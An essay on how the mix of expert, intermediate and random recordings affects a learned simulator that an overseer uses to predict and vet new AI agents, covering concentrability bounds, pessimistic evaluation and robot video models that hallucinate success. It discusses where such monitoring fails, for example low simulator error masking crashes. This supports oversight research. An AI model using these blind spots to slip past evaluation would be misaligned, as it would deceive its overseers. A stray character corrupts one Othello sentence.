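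The ideal data would therefore be 47% on the path, 35% near misses and 18% far off. The overseer can't record regions directly, only agents, but a mix of 8.4% expert, 77.6% intermediate and 14.0% random recordings produces those proportions. Without an intermediate agent, the best mix would be 27% expert and 73% random. Its coefficient would be 2.9, because neither agent is near the vase very often.

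This mix is right only for these three targets. The same calculation for other sets of targets gives quite different answers:

| Targets | Lowest all-policy coefficient from the three sources | Expert | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New expert | 1.02 | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| New expert and weak agent | 1.5 | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| All three | 1.7 | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| All three and a random agent | 2.1 | 17% | 42% | 41% |

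For a fixed list of agents, you can also bound C without knowing the occupancies. If recordings of an agent make up a share w of the data, every pair is at least w times as common in the data as it is for that agent, so C is at most 1/w. Equal amounts of data from 20 saved versions of a policy therefore guarantee a coefficient of at most 20 for each version. The actual coefficient is usually much lower because the versions visit many of the same pairs.

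Coverability is useful even when nobody knows the ideal distribution. Xie and colleagues proved that when coverability is low, an existing exploration algorithm can learn a good policy efficiently without being told which data to look for. Their proof assumes the algorithm's class of value functions is rich enough in a technical sense.

### Why a little random noise covers so little

A simple way to diversify recordings is to make an expert policy act at random some of the time. If there are four possible actions and the policy picks one uniformly at random on 20% of steps, each of the three actions that the expert would not choose has a probability of 5%. If a reckless agent always takes three particular wrong actions in a row, and no other route leads to the same place, the recordings contain that place 0.05³ times as often as the reckless agent visits it, or once for every 8,000 visits.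 The ratio is one in 20 for one wrong action, one in 400 for two and one in 3.2 million for five.

Even a completely random policy does better here, with a factor of 4³, or 64. Demonstrations that deliberately steer the arm through those three actions also do well. If they make up 1% of the data, the factor is at most 100 by the 1/w rule.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call the general problem the curse of horizon. If a target policy is at most C_A times as likely as the recorded one to take any action in any state, it can be up to C_A^H times as likely to produce a given sequence of H steps. Over 50 steps, this upper bound is 2.7 when C_A is 1.02 and 117 when C_A is 1.1. They note that operators of one-step decision systems, such as recommenders, often add a small amount of uniform exploration. In those systems H is 1, so the bound is just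 C_A.

Coverage of states and actions is often much better than coverage of whole sequences, because different sequences can lead to the same state. Jiang and Xie give the extreme example of a world with one state and two actions. Random data covers any particular sequence of 50 actions only once in 2^50 attempts on average, yet it contains plenty of examples of both actions in the only state. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that, in general, its coefficient for states and actions is never larger than the one for sequences and can be exponentially smaller.

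In the vase task, the factor of 8,000 therefore depends on whether the policy corrects its course between wrong actions. If each slip towards the vase moves the arm a little closer and the policy never corrects its course, three slips at any time during a 50-step episode bring the arm as close as three in a row. 46% of recorded episodes contain at least three slips. If the expert corrects every slip at once, the figure falls back towards 1 in 8,000. Noisy recordings of an expert that is better at recovering therefore contain less information about what happens to agents that don't recover.

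A simulator that takes the entire history as input loses this advantage, because two different histories never merge. Restricting the input to the last few images can restore it, provided those images contain everything that matters.

Any fixed data-collecting policy chosen without knowledge of the environment is also limited in how well it can do. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that learning a nearly optimal policy from such data can require a number of episodes proportional to A^min(S−1, H), for A actions, S states and episodes of H steps. With 4 actions, 11 states and 10 steps, that factor is about a million. The theorem is about learning a policy rather than predicting one, but the same problem affects both, because the recorded policy may almost never produce the crucial sequence of actions.

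### Why an overseer needs more than coverage of one good agent

Much of the recent theory requires only that the data cover one good policy. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) presents a method that keeps every candidate model that fits the recordings about as well as the best one. It values each policy by its lowest predicted return among those models and picks the policy with the highest value. A policy that strays from the data usually gets a low value, because at least one of the models predicts a very low return for it. The learner can therefore ignore the reckless agent, but an overseer may have to decide whether to let that agent act.

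Ko and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in training policies under safety constraints. Many algorithms must estimate how badly each intermediate policy violates the constraints, and the estimates are unreliable for policies that the data don't support. They reformulate the problem so that the algorithm never has to evaluate those policies, but an overseer can't avoid evaluating them because evaluation is its whole job.

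An overseer could still borrow the pessimism, by clearing an agent only if its lowest predicted return is acceptable. As long as the real dynamics are among the candidate models that remain, the lowest prediction can't be higher than the truth, so there are no false clearances on the agent's expected return. Uehara and Sun prove that this holds with high probability for all policies at once, if the original set of candidates contains the real dynamics. Poor coverage then causes false alarms. The gap between the real return and the lowest prediction is at most proportional to

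$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of recorded steps, |𝓜| is the number of candidate models and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Keeping the gap the same for an agent with C = 30 as for one with C = 2 takes 15 times as many recordings.

Nobody can search through every neural network that fits the data, so the usual substitute is a small ensemble. That ensemble may contain no model that predicts the disaster, in which case its members' predictions can agree and still be wrong, as on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch.

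### The objection that the ratio ignores generalisation

A concentrability coefficient treats an unrecorded action as if the simulator had no information about it. Real models generalise, as the gradual rise in error that Janner and colleagues measured suggests. With continuous movements, C can easily be infinite for an agent that the simulator predicts well. Uehara and Sun say that in large or continuous spaces the ratio can become so large that the guarantee no longer gives a useful bound.

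Part of the worry is about details that have nothing to do with the agent. A camera image of the vase task includes the light, the shadows and whoever walks past in the background, so no two images are the same. Xie and colleagues prove that such details do not raise coverability. If each image determines the underlying state, the task is no harder to cover when described by images than when described by positions and speeds. Adding a background that changes over time regardless of the agent's actions does not make it harder to cover either.

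These results concern the best possible data, not the recordings the overseer actually has. If all the recordings come from daytime, the coefficient for an arm that works at night is infinite, however many recordings there are.

Uehara and Sun meet the objection more directly, with a coefficient that depends on what the model can learn. It compares errors instead of frequencies:

$$C^\dagger_\pi=\sup_{P'\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\bigl[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2\bigr]}.$$

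TV is the total variation distance, which is half the L1 error. For each candidate model P′, the fraction divides the model's squared error on the target agent's steps by its squared error on the recordings. The coefficient is the largest of these fractions, so it is large only if some candidate has a much larger error on the agent's steps than on the recordings. It never exceeds the ordinary concentrability coefficient.

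Suppose pushing the globe with force a moves it by θa plus some noise, and the simulator only has to learn θ. All the recorded pushes have a force of 1, and the new agent pushes with a force of 3. The ratio of frequencies is infinite, since the recordings contain no pushes of force 3. But an error in θ causes a prediction error three times as large at force 3 as at force 1, so the ratio of squared errors is 9. For models that are linear in known features of the state and action, Uehara and Sun use a general version of this ratio, called the relative condition number. It is the ratio for the direction in feature space that the agent uses most compared with the data.

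They also consider worlds made of separate parts, each of which depends on only a few others. In such worlds, the data need to cover the situations of each part, not every combination. If the globe and the vase can each be in ten places and do not affect each other, the data need to cover ten situations for each object instead of a hundred pairs. The model needs this structure built in, though, because the AnyGoal experiments suggest that it won't learn to combine familiar pieces by itself.

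The lower coefficient is therefore correct only if the assumptions behind it are. If a push with a force of 3 tips the globe over, the formula θa is wrong, and so is the figure of 9. A more flexible model avoids that mistake but loses most of the benefit. Uehara and Sun show that their coefficient equals the ordinary one when the model can learn each state and action separately. A large neural network lies somewhere in between. It can surely represent some functions that fit all the recordings but fail elsewhere, which makes the coefficient huge, although training may rarely produce them.

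*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses a less pessimistic measure than the worst case, weighting each candidate model by its probability given the data. Its Bayesian coefficient is the average squared error on the agent's steps divided by the average squared error on the recordings, with both averages taken over the weighted candidates. Ni, Derman and colleagues prove that this coefficient never exceeds the worst-case figure for the same candidates, and it can be finite when that figure is infinite.

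The proof uses two candidates. One is slightly wrong everywhere, with a squared error of, say, 0.01. The other is perfect on the recordings but has a squared error of 0.2 on the agent's steps. The second candidate makes the worst-case coefficient infinite. The Bayesian coefficient is only 1.2 if that candidate has a probability of 1%, and 21 if it has a probability of 50%.

The problem is that only assumptions made before seeing the data can justify giving the second candidate a probability of 1%, since it fits the recordings better than the first. Ni and colleagues designed their method for an agent that can try an unfamiliar action, notice that it was a mistake and adapt. Averaging over candidates is reasonable for such an agent, but it is a weaker basis for approving a movement that might break the vase.

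### What the overseer can compute

Calculating any of these coefficients requires knowing where the target agent goes, which is what the overseer wants the simulator to find out. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating coverage with proxies such as an estimated density ratio or the ridge leverage score, which measures how unusual an action's features are compared with the recorded ones. If coverage looks poor, Steier advises delaying deployment until there are more data.

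An overseer who can run the agent's policy can partly avoid this problem. The argument that switched from the world to the simulator also works in the other direction, giving a bound that uses the agent's occupancy inside the simulator. Ni and colleagues use this form in their proofs. The overseer can run the agent in the simulator thousands of times, count where it goes and compare the counts with the recordings. The resulting coefficient gives a valid bound even if the simulator is wrong about where the agent would really go, because the first wrong prediction must happen at a state and action that the simulated agent visits.

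The comparison must include actions as well as states. If the simulator ignores a reckless command and shows the expert's detour instead, every simulated state resembles states in the recordings. Only the combination of position and command is rare, so counting states alone would miss it.

Even then, an overseer cannot calculate some quantities reliably. The coefficients of Uehara and Sun and of Ni and colleagues depend on the real dynamics, so an overseer can calculate them only under assumptions about those dynamics. The average L1 error is hard to measure when outcomes are random, because each recorded step shows one outcome and not the probabilities of all of them. C depends most on the rarest behaviour in the data, where the counts are least reliable. If a region contains three independent recorded examples, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true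 ratio could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to five times the estimate.

If nobody has built the careless agents in the vase specification yet, there is no policy to run, but the overseer can use upper limits on occupancy instead. Suppose the overseer can safely assume that no careless agent spends more than 70% of its steps in near misses or more than 40% far off the path. With the mix of 8% expert, 78% intermediate and 14% random data, C is then at most 2.3 for every such agent. Without any assumption, C is at most 5.7, which is 1 divided by the rarest region's share of the data. These limits are low because there are only three regions. With a million regions, at least one must contain no more than a millionth of the data, so the limit on C without assumptions about the agent would be at least a million.

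## What expert, random and intermediate data each contribute

The coverage calculation for the vase task used invented figures for where expert, intermediate and random agents spend their time. Experiments with real datasets give a better idea of what each kind of data contributes. Expert data show the states that lead to success, but rarely the results of a bad action. Random data show the results of many kinds of actions, but only in states that an agent can reach by acting randomly. Intermediate data include mistakes in states that only a fairly skilled agent reaches.

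Most of these experiments measured the return of a policy trained on the data, but an overseer needs to know how accurately a simulator trained on the data predicts other agents. A dataset can be good for training a policy and bad for training a simulator, or the reverse.

### The standard datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try anything in the world. Researchers often compare methods on D4RL, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. For its simulated robots that hop, walk or run, the main kinds of dataset are:

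- Random: recordings of a policy whose parameters are random and untrained.
- Medium: recordings of one partly trained policy.
- Medium-replay: everything the agent did during training until it reached the medium level.
- Medium-expert: equal amounts of medium and expert data.
- Expert: recordings of a fully trained policy.

Medium and medium-replay data are both intermediate, but medium-replay data is more varied. A medium dataset comes from a single policy, whereas a medium-replay dataset comes from every version of the policy up to that point in training.

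*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2021) uses a slightly different set of datasets. The random and expert datasets are much the same as above. The noisy dataset comes from an expert that acts at random on 20% of steps, and the replay dataset is an agent's whole training history. The mixed dataset is 80% random and 20% expert, so it contains no intermediate behaviour. In the vase example, leaving out the intermediate agent raised the lowest achievable coefficient for the three targets from 1.7 to 2.9.

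### Measuring quality and coverage

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a dataset D with two numbers. Trajectory quality is the average return of the recordings, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best known policy scores 1:

$$\mathrm{TQ}(D)=\frac{\bar g(D)-\bar g_{\text{random}}}{\bar g_{\text{expert}}-\bar g_{\text{random}}}.$$

State-action coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the dataset, u(D), divided by the number in a replay dataset of the same size:

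$$\mathrm{SACo}(D)=\frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{replay}})}.$$

The 150 datasets came from six small environments. On average, the expert datasets had the highest quality but low coverage, while the random and mixed datasets had low quality but higher coverage. The replay datasets had a good balance of both.

Counting different pairs is simple, but it ignores how often each pair occurs. Suppose a dataset has a million steps, of which 990,000 repeat one pair and the other 10,000 are all different. It contains 10,001 different pairs. A measure based on entropy gives a very different picture. If p is each pair's share of the data, then

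$$H=-\sum p\ln p$$

is the entropy, and e^H is the effective number of pairs, which equals N when N pairs are equally common. Here it is only 1.2. An agent that spends its time evenly among the 10,000 rare pairs has a concentrability coefficient of 100, despite the impressive count. Schweighofer and colleagues considered entropy too, but preferred the count because it was easier to interpret and gave similar results in their experiments.

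Neither number depends on a target agent. A robot arm waving in empty air can produce a wide variety of positions and movements without ever coming near the vase. An overseer can use state-action coverage to notice that a dataset is narrow, but a high value doesn't establish that the data cover the reckless agent's behaviour.

### What carries over from policy returns

Schweighofer and colleagues trained nine algorithms on their datasets in 6,750 runs and measured the return of the resulting policies. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, worked well only with high-quality data. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn a value for each action and pick the one with the highest value, needed high coverage. Algorithms that keep the new policy close to the recorded one did well if either quality or coverage was high.

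Other studies of policy returns broadly agree. In a small grid world, *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) found that DQN failed on expert data but did well on random data. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that DQN needed coverage even when the recordings were good, whereas a more pessimistic algorithm did not. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studied games with very many players, found that coverage correlated strongly with performance. Quality was a weaker predictor except for purely expert or purely random data.

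None of the nine algorithms in the first study learned a simulator, but the findings about coverage probably carry over to simulators better than those about quality. DQN fails on narrow data because it has to estimate the value of actions that were not recorded, and a simulator would have to predict the results of those same actions. Data quality matters for behavioural cloning because it copies whatever actions are in the data. A recording of an arm knocking over the vase is a bad example to copy, but it is useful for training a simulator, which must predict such events.

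Methods that improve policies can even make a simulator worse. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, studied datasets with many poor recordings and a few good ones. Algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour fail to make full use of the good ones. One remedy in the paper is to give each recording a weight proportional to

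$$e^{G/\alpha},$$

where G is its return on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is a setting. If α is 0.1, for example, the best recording gets about 22,000 times the weight of the worst. This is sensible for training a policy, but a simulator trained with those weights would learn almost nothing from the recordings in which the vase falls.

An overseer learns more from a policy's returns when the test pushes the policy off its usual path. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) disturbed the joint commands of simulated legged robots, as a faulty motor might. Policies trained on fixed data were more vulnerable than those trained by trial and error, and their robustness depended on the coverage of the data. Training on recordings with disturbed actions did not significantly improve the policies, but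 the study didn't test whether such recordings improve a simulator.

### Simulators trained on an agent's whole history

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) used data from five snapshots of a policy during training, ranging from random to optimal movements, for each of five simulated systems. Each dataset had 500 episodes. The study didn't compare different mixes of snapshots, so it doesn't show what each one contributed.

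Planning with a learned simulator can earn high reward even when some of the simulator's predictions are wrong. For four of the five systems, planning with the learned simulator earned almost as much reward as planning with the true dynamics. Yet the simulator for one of these four, a cup with a ball on a string, sometimes let the ball pass through the top of the cup. For the fifth system, a humanoid, the planner found actions that made the simulated body float in mid-air. The varied training data did not prevent either mistake.

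Lutter and colleagues also trained simulators to predict several steps ahead. Training on longer sequences kept reducing the prediction error, but planning worked best with sequences of three to five steps and got worse on some tasks with very long ones. They measured the error on a held-out fifth of the same dataset. Neither this error nor the reward from planning measures how accurately the simulator predicts agents that contributed no data.

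The most detailed study of what kinds of data a simulator needs is *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, from September 2025. It used DreamerV3, a method that learns a simulator and trains a policy entirely inside it. The 31 tasks included walking robots, robot arms and simple video games, with a million steps of data for each. The researchers compared three learners:

- The active agent collects its own data as it learns, so it can correct its simulator wherever its policy goes.
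- The passive agent has the active agent's complete data from the start, but adds nothing of its own.
- The tandem agent gets the same batches of data as the active agent in the same order, but starts with different random parameters.

The passive and tandem agents usually scored lower than the active agent, and their simulators had much larger errors on their own rollouts. In a maze, only the active agent learned to reach the goal. The training data contained a median of 650 visits per cell along the active agent's path, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. At one point, the passive agent's simulator showed the ball near the goal when it was still far away.

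The passive agent contributed no recordings, so its simulator's error on the agent's rollouts is a kind of test on a held-out agent. The test is harsh because the policy could exploit the simulator's mistakes during training.

In another experiment, the researchers froze the active agent's final simulator and trained a new policy inside it. The new policy still scored worse on some tasks, so a simulator good enough for one agent was not always good enough to train another on the same task.

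The study measures simulator error with the world-model loss, which combines errors in predicting observations, rewards, the end of an episode and the simulator's own internal state. This loss can stay low even when an agent performs badly, as it did for a passive agent in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The researchers suggest this happened because a collision sends the agent straight back to a familiar starting point. For the same reason, an overseer who averages errors over whole episodes could overlook a bad prediction just before a crash.

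### Expert, early and mixed recordings

The same researchers then split the active agent's data in half, labelling the first 500,000 steps suboptimal and the second 500,000 expert. The "expert" data therefore came from later in training, not from a finished policy or a skilled person, whose demonstrations would probably be even less varied. A third dataset of the same size came from the whole history.

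Passive agents trained on the expert half scored lowest, and the simulator's error on their rollouts was high and kept growing during training. The mixed data generally gave better scores than the suboptimal half, so the late, expert recordings were useful when combined with earlier ones.

The maze was an exception. The active agent had learned the route by the halfway point, so most of its later recordings repeated it. Because the dataset size was fixed, each repeated recording replaced a more varied one. The passive agent with mixed data eventually did worse than the one with suboptimal data, and the mixed-data simulator had a slightly higher error. In the vase task, the simulator may learn a lot about lifting the globe from the first few hundred successful attempts but little more from the next few thousand.

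### Data from deliberate exploration

The active agents in those experiments were trying to do well at the task. In other experiments in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, the agent that collected the data also received a reward for going where an ensemble of predictors disagreed:

$$r=w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}\,r_{\text{disagreement}},\qquad w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}=1.$$

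With w_expl = 1, the agent ignored the task and only explored. Passive agents trained on this data generally scored higher than the active agents that had collected it, and on some tasks they matched active agents that had pursued the task from the start. They did much worse on two hard tasks: making a four-legged robot run and having an arm pick up and place an object.

Combining the two rewards worked better on the hard tasks. The exploration weights that gave the best policies were 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the arm and the maze. These weights may not give the best simulator for oversight, because pure exploration often produced low simulator errors even far from the usual routes. In one sparse-reward task, the passive agent scored poorly although its simulator's error was low. Its data probably contained too few rewards to learn the task, which is a serious problem for a policy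 but a minor one for a simulator.

Exploration data could therefore be more useful to an overseer than the scores suggest. The evidence is indirect, though, because each error came from the rollouts of an agent trained in the simulator, and no experiment tested one simulator on a range of outside agents.

### Adding a little data from the new agent

In some runs, the passive agent also collected its own data, recording 2,000 steps at regular intervals. This new data amounted to 1%, 10% or 50% of the original data. With 10%, the agent's scores recovered to the active agent's level and the simulator's error fell noticeably. With 1%, training became unstable on several tasks, and the agent sometimes did worse than with no new data.

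An adaptive rule needed less data. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran four test episodes and calculated

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{simulator loss on the agent's new episodes}}{\text{simulator loss on the training data}}.$$

If the ratio was above 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. Across the 31 tasks, this added between 0% and 20.3% to the data, with an average of 5.67%, and worked about as well as adding 10% on a fixed schedule. In tests on three tasks, a threshold of 1.2 added about 10% without a significant improvement, and a threshold of 2.0 made training less stable.

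An overseer could use the same ratio to check whether a new agent has moved beyond the simulator's data. But the 5.67% doesn't include the test episodes. In the maze, each check takes four episodes, or 2,000 steps, as many as the rule collects when the ratio is too high. 200 checks would take 400,000 steps of real behaviour by an agent that the simulator may not predict well. The rule also added no data in Freeway, the game where the error could stay low while the agent did badly. An overseer would need a way to run the test episodes safely, and a separate count of failures that the simulator didn't predict.

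### Rules that skilled behaviour hides

Random behaviour can reveal rules that skilled behaviour never tests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using models trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and the rest from random walks through the streets.

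All the models nearly always predicted a legal next turn, but this is a weak test. The researchers illustrate why with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with space for 1,000. A model that knows nothing about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore tested whether the models had learned the map. A model that has should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same junction with the same destination, and different continuations if the junction or destination differs. They also forced the models to take random detours and checked whether they could still produce a legal route to the destination.

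| Training routes | Training tokens | Recognises the same situation | Recognises different situations | Legal routes with detours on 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

(A perfect model would score 1 in the third and fourth columns. The fourth column gives recall, the share of true differences that the model finds.)

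A taxi that always takes the shortest route makes no pointless turns, so a turn missing from its recordings could be either illegal or legal but pointless. A random walk eventually takes every legal turn, so a turn that never appears is probably illegal.

The model trained on random walks also had far more data and a much larger network than the model trained on plain shortest routes, but these differences probably don't explain most of the result. The model trained on routes with traffic had the same large network as the random-walk model and 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, yet it scored barely better than the latter. Switching from traffic routes to random walks less than tripled the data but raised the score for recognising different situations from 0.24 to 1.00.

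The tests favoured the random-walk model in two ways. Vafa and colleagues generated the test routes with random walks, so the routes resembled that model's training data. They also counted a turn as possible only if the model gave it a probability above 1%. A model that perfectly predicted taxis taking the shortest route would give a legal but inefficient turn almost no probability, so it would score worse even if it had learned that the turn was legal. This second problem affects the detour test less, because each model generated its own route after a detour. With detours on half of all turns, the random-walk model still produced legal routes 97% of the time, while the other two models never did.

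These models predict a driver's next turn, whereas an overseer's simulator receives the action as an input. The simulator still can't learn the result of an action nobody took, so the comparison is relevant to oversight but doesn't test it directly.

The results were similar in Othello. One model was trained on championship games and another on synthetic games, and both did well on earlier tests. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model produced legal games only 5% of the time, while the synthetic model did so 97% of the time.の championship model scored 0.00 for recognising when two openings led to the same board, and the synthetic model scored 0.98. Data volume may explain part of this gap, since a program can produce far more games than tournaments can.

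Even when trained on random data, the taxi model failed about half the time to recognise that two situations were the same. When researchers tried to reconstruct a street map from its routes, the map needed impossible streets and flyovers. An overseer would therefore need to test such a simulator on more than its next prediction.

### When coverage matters more than quality

In some tasks, random data can be better even for training a policy. van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, studied how to schedule factory jobs on machines. A schedule is built one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible.

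Policies were trained on schedules from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (which repeatedly combines and changes good schedules), both together, or random choices. The last column below shows how much longer the trained policy's schedules took, on average, than the best known ones.

| Source of schedules | Schedules per problem | Quality | Coverage | Excess time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
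| Dispatching rules | 16 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 0.89 | 3.0 | 13.1% |
| Both | 216 | 0.81 | 4.0 | 11.3% |
| Random | 100 | 0.58 | 7.7 | 10.7% |

Training on random schedules gave the best policy, although even the best of those schedules took 28% longer than the best known ones. Across these and some additional datasets, coverage had a rank correlation of −0.95 with excess time, while quality had no significant correlation. The coverage figures partly reflect dataset size, since there were over six times as many random schedules as dispatching-rule schedules. But the genetic algorithm produced twice as many schedules as the random method and fewer than half as many different state-action pairs, so size can't explain that difference.

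The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Behavioural cloning did best with the genetic algorithm's data, and another algorithm, which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions, did worst with random data.

van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the success of random data to two features of scheduling. The reward at every step measures exactly how much the latest choice delays the finish. Every schedule also has the same number of steps, so a random scheduler gets as far through the problem as a good one. They tested the second feature by giving each recording a 10% chance of ending at every step. In problems with about 50 operations, only about one recording in 200 would then reach the end. Random data went from slightly the best source to the worst, with an excess time of 39%, compared with 27% for dispatching rules.

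The informative reward matters less to an overseer, since a simulator can learn what happens next without any reward. It is still just as important that the recordings reach the later stages of the task. If random recordings end before the robot lifts the globe, they contain no information about carrying it past the vase, however varied they are.

### When random data never reach the relevant states

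*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* describes a fully random policy as covering actions well, but only in the states it can reach. Suppose the arm moves 1 centimetre per step in a new random direction each time. After 50 steps, it is typically only about 7 centimetres from its starting point, because most of its movements cancel out. If the vase is 30 centimetres away, these recordings are nearly useless for predicting collisions. Holding each random direction for 10 steps increases the typical distance to about 22 centimetres, and holding one for the whole episode increases it to 50.

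The kind of random data therefore matters. *Random Actions vs Random Policies* (Hanna, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) compared two ways of collecting it. One took random actions, holding each for a fixed number of steps. The other used small neural networks with random parameters, whose actions depend on the current state. The paper also tested an equal mix of the two.

Unlike most of the studies above, this one measured a simulator's accuracy on other behaviour. The test trajectories came from Novelty Search, a method that looks for behaviour unlike any it has already found. The table shows the average error at the end of a full episode, which lasted 300 steps for the ball and cup and 250 for the 20-joint arm. Errors can be compared only within a task.

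| Task | Training episodes | Random policies | Random actions | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and cup | 5 | 4.1 | 26.6 | 7.1 |
| Ball and cup | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Arm with walls | 5 | 16.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Arm with walls | 20 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Arm without walls | 5 | 20.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Arm without walls | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The cup has to swing the ball to get it moving upwards. Random policies tend towards extreme actions, so they did this more often and their data covered more of the ball's possible positions. With the arm, this tendency was a disadvantage because hitting a wall or another part of the arm ended the episode. Five episodes from random policies therefore gave the simulator too little data. Most of the differences shrank after 20 episodes. Some of the averages are also uncertain. For example, the average of 26.6 has a standard deviation of 58.

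Using half of each was never much worse than the better method for the arm, and it avoided the largest errors on all three tasks. It is therefore a reasonable choice for an overseer who doesn't know which kind of random behaviour will reach the important states. For the vase task, the recordings should also continue after the arm first touches the vase, because the later steps show whether the vase falls or settles back.

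## Simulators for robots: demonstrations, play and failures

Random behaviour is easy to record in a simulated ball-and-cup game, but on a real robot it takes hours of machine time and can break things. Most robot datasets instead consist of demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot until it completes a task. Demonstrations contain many good grasps and very few bad ones, so a simulator trained on them tends to show success even when the real robot would fail.

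### How demonstrations lead to false successes

Many recent robot simulators are action-conditioned video models. Such a model takes the latest camera images, the position of the robot and a series of commands, and generates the images that would follow. If x_t stands for the images and position at time t, and a_t for the command, the model learns

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},a_{1:t}).$$

An ordinary video generator prompted to show a robot arm picking up a globe can show any plausible pick-up, but an action-conditioned model has to show what the specific commands it is given would do, even if the gripper would miss the globe.

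In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) took a model already trained on internet video and trained it further on robot recordings. During this training, they added random noise to the real future images, and the model learned to identify the noise. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 50 steps. Each prediction covers one second, so a ten-second attempt takes ten predictions, each built on the one before.

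Suppose demonstrators always close the gripper within 5 millimetres of the globe's centre, and the globe rises every time. A simulator trained on these recordings could learn that the globe rises when the gripper closes around it, or when the gripper closes anywhere near it. Both rules fit the recordings equally well, so training doesn't penalise the wrong one. When a weaker policy closes the gripper 3 centimetres off-centre, the simulator may show a perfect lift.

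Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success", the most common error in their simulators trained on human recordings. The humanoid robot company 1X described the same bias in a 2025 report on its own simulator. When the training data lacked failures, objects in the generated video shifted into positions that made them easier to handle, the gripper could grasp from too far away, and obstacles got in the way less than they should have. Earlier simulators such as WorldGym also learned almost entirely from demonstrations, and the overestimates that WorldFailBench and GigaWorld-1 found may have a similar cause.

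A simple formula gives the effect on a policy's predicted success rate. If the real rate is s and the simulator turns a share h of failures into successes, the predicted rate is

$$\hat s=s+h(1-s).$$

If the simulator shows half of real failures as successes (h = 0.5), a policy with a real success rate of 80% appears to succeed 90% of the time, and one with a real rate of 20% appears to succeed 60% of the time. The simulator therefore overestimates worse policies by more. It still ranks policies correctly if h is the same for all of them, but the ranking can be wrong if h depends on the kind of failure. For example, a simulator that shows dropped objects correctly but turns missed grasps into successes will overrate policies that miss.

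### A robot that plays by itself

Yin and colleagues collected their data with a system that needed very little human help:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, receives the current camera image and proposes a short task, such as putting the carrot in the white bowl.
2. A robot policy called π0.5, which turns images and instructions into movements, attempts the task. The system records the attempt whether or not it succeeds.
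3. The next task starts from wherever the last attempt left the objects. If one has drifted towards the edge of the robot's reach, the vision-language model tells the robot to bring it back.

The prompt encourages unusual verbs and descriptions. The policy handles "pick up the object" well, but its behaviour varies a lot when told to slide the carrot near "the beige container". This variation, normally a fault, is useful here because it produces missed grasps, slips and collisions that nobody had to plan. The researchers had considered sending the robot wherever the simulator's predictions were most uncertain. They found this hard to run reliably, because they would have had to keep retraining the simulator and the exploration signal would have drifted.

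The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight, and collected 30 hours of play with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, two blocks, and a towel. Limits on the joints and the workspace kept the robot from making drastic movements, but they also restrict what the simulator can learn. Data collected this way contains almost nothing relevant to an overseer worried about an arm hitting the vase at full speed.

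### Robot play compared with human recordings

For comparison, people steered the same robot through 6 hours of successful demonstrations and 6 hours of human play, in which they handled the objects without a set task. The researchers tested simulators trained on each kind of data on 533 clips from more than 20 policies. Human annotators had sorted the clips into successes and five kinds of failure. Each simulator received the start of a clip and the real commands, and generated the rest of the clip.

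The table gives the LPIPS error, which measures how different two images look according to a neural network's internal features. Lower is better.

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
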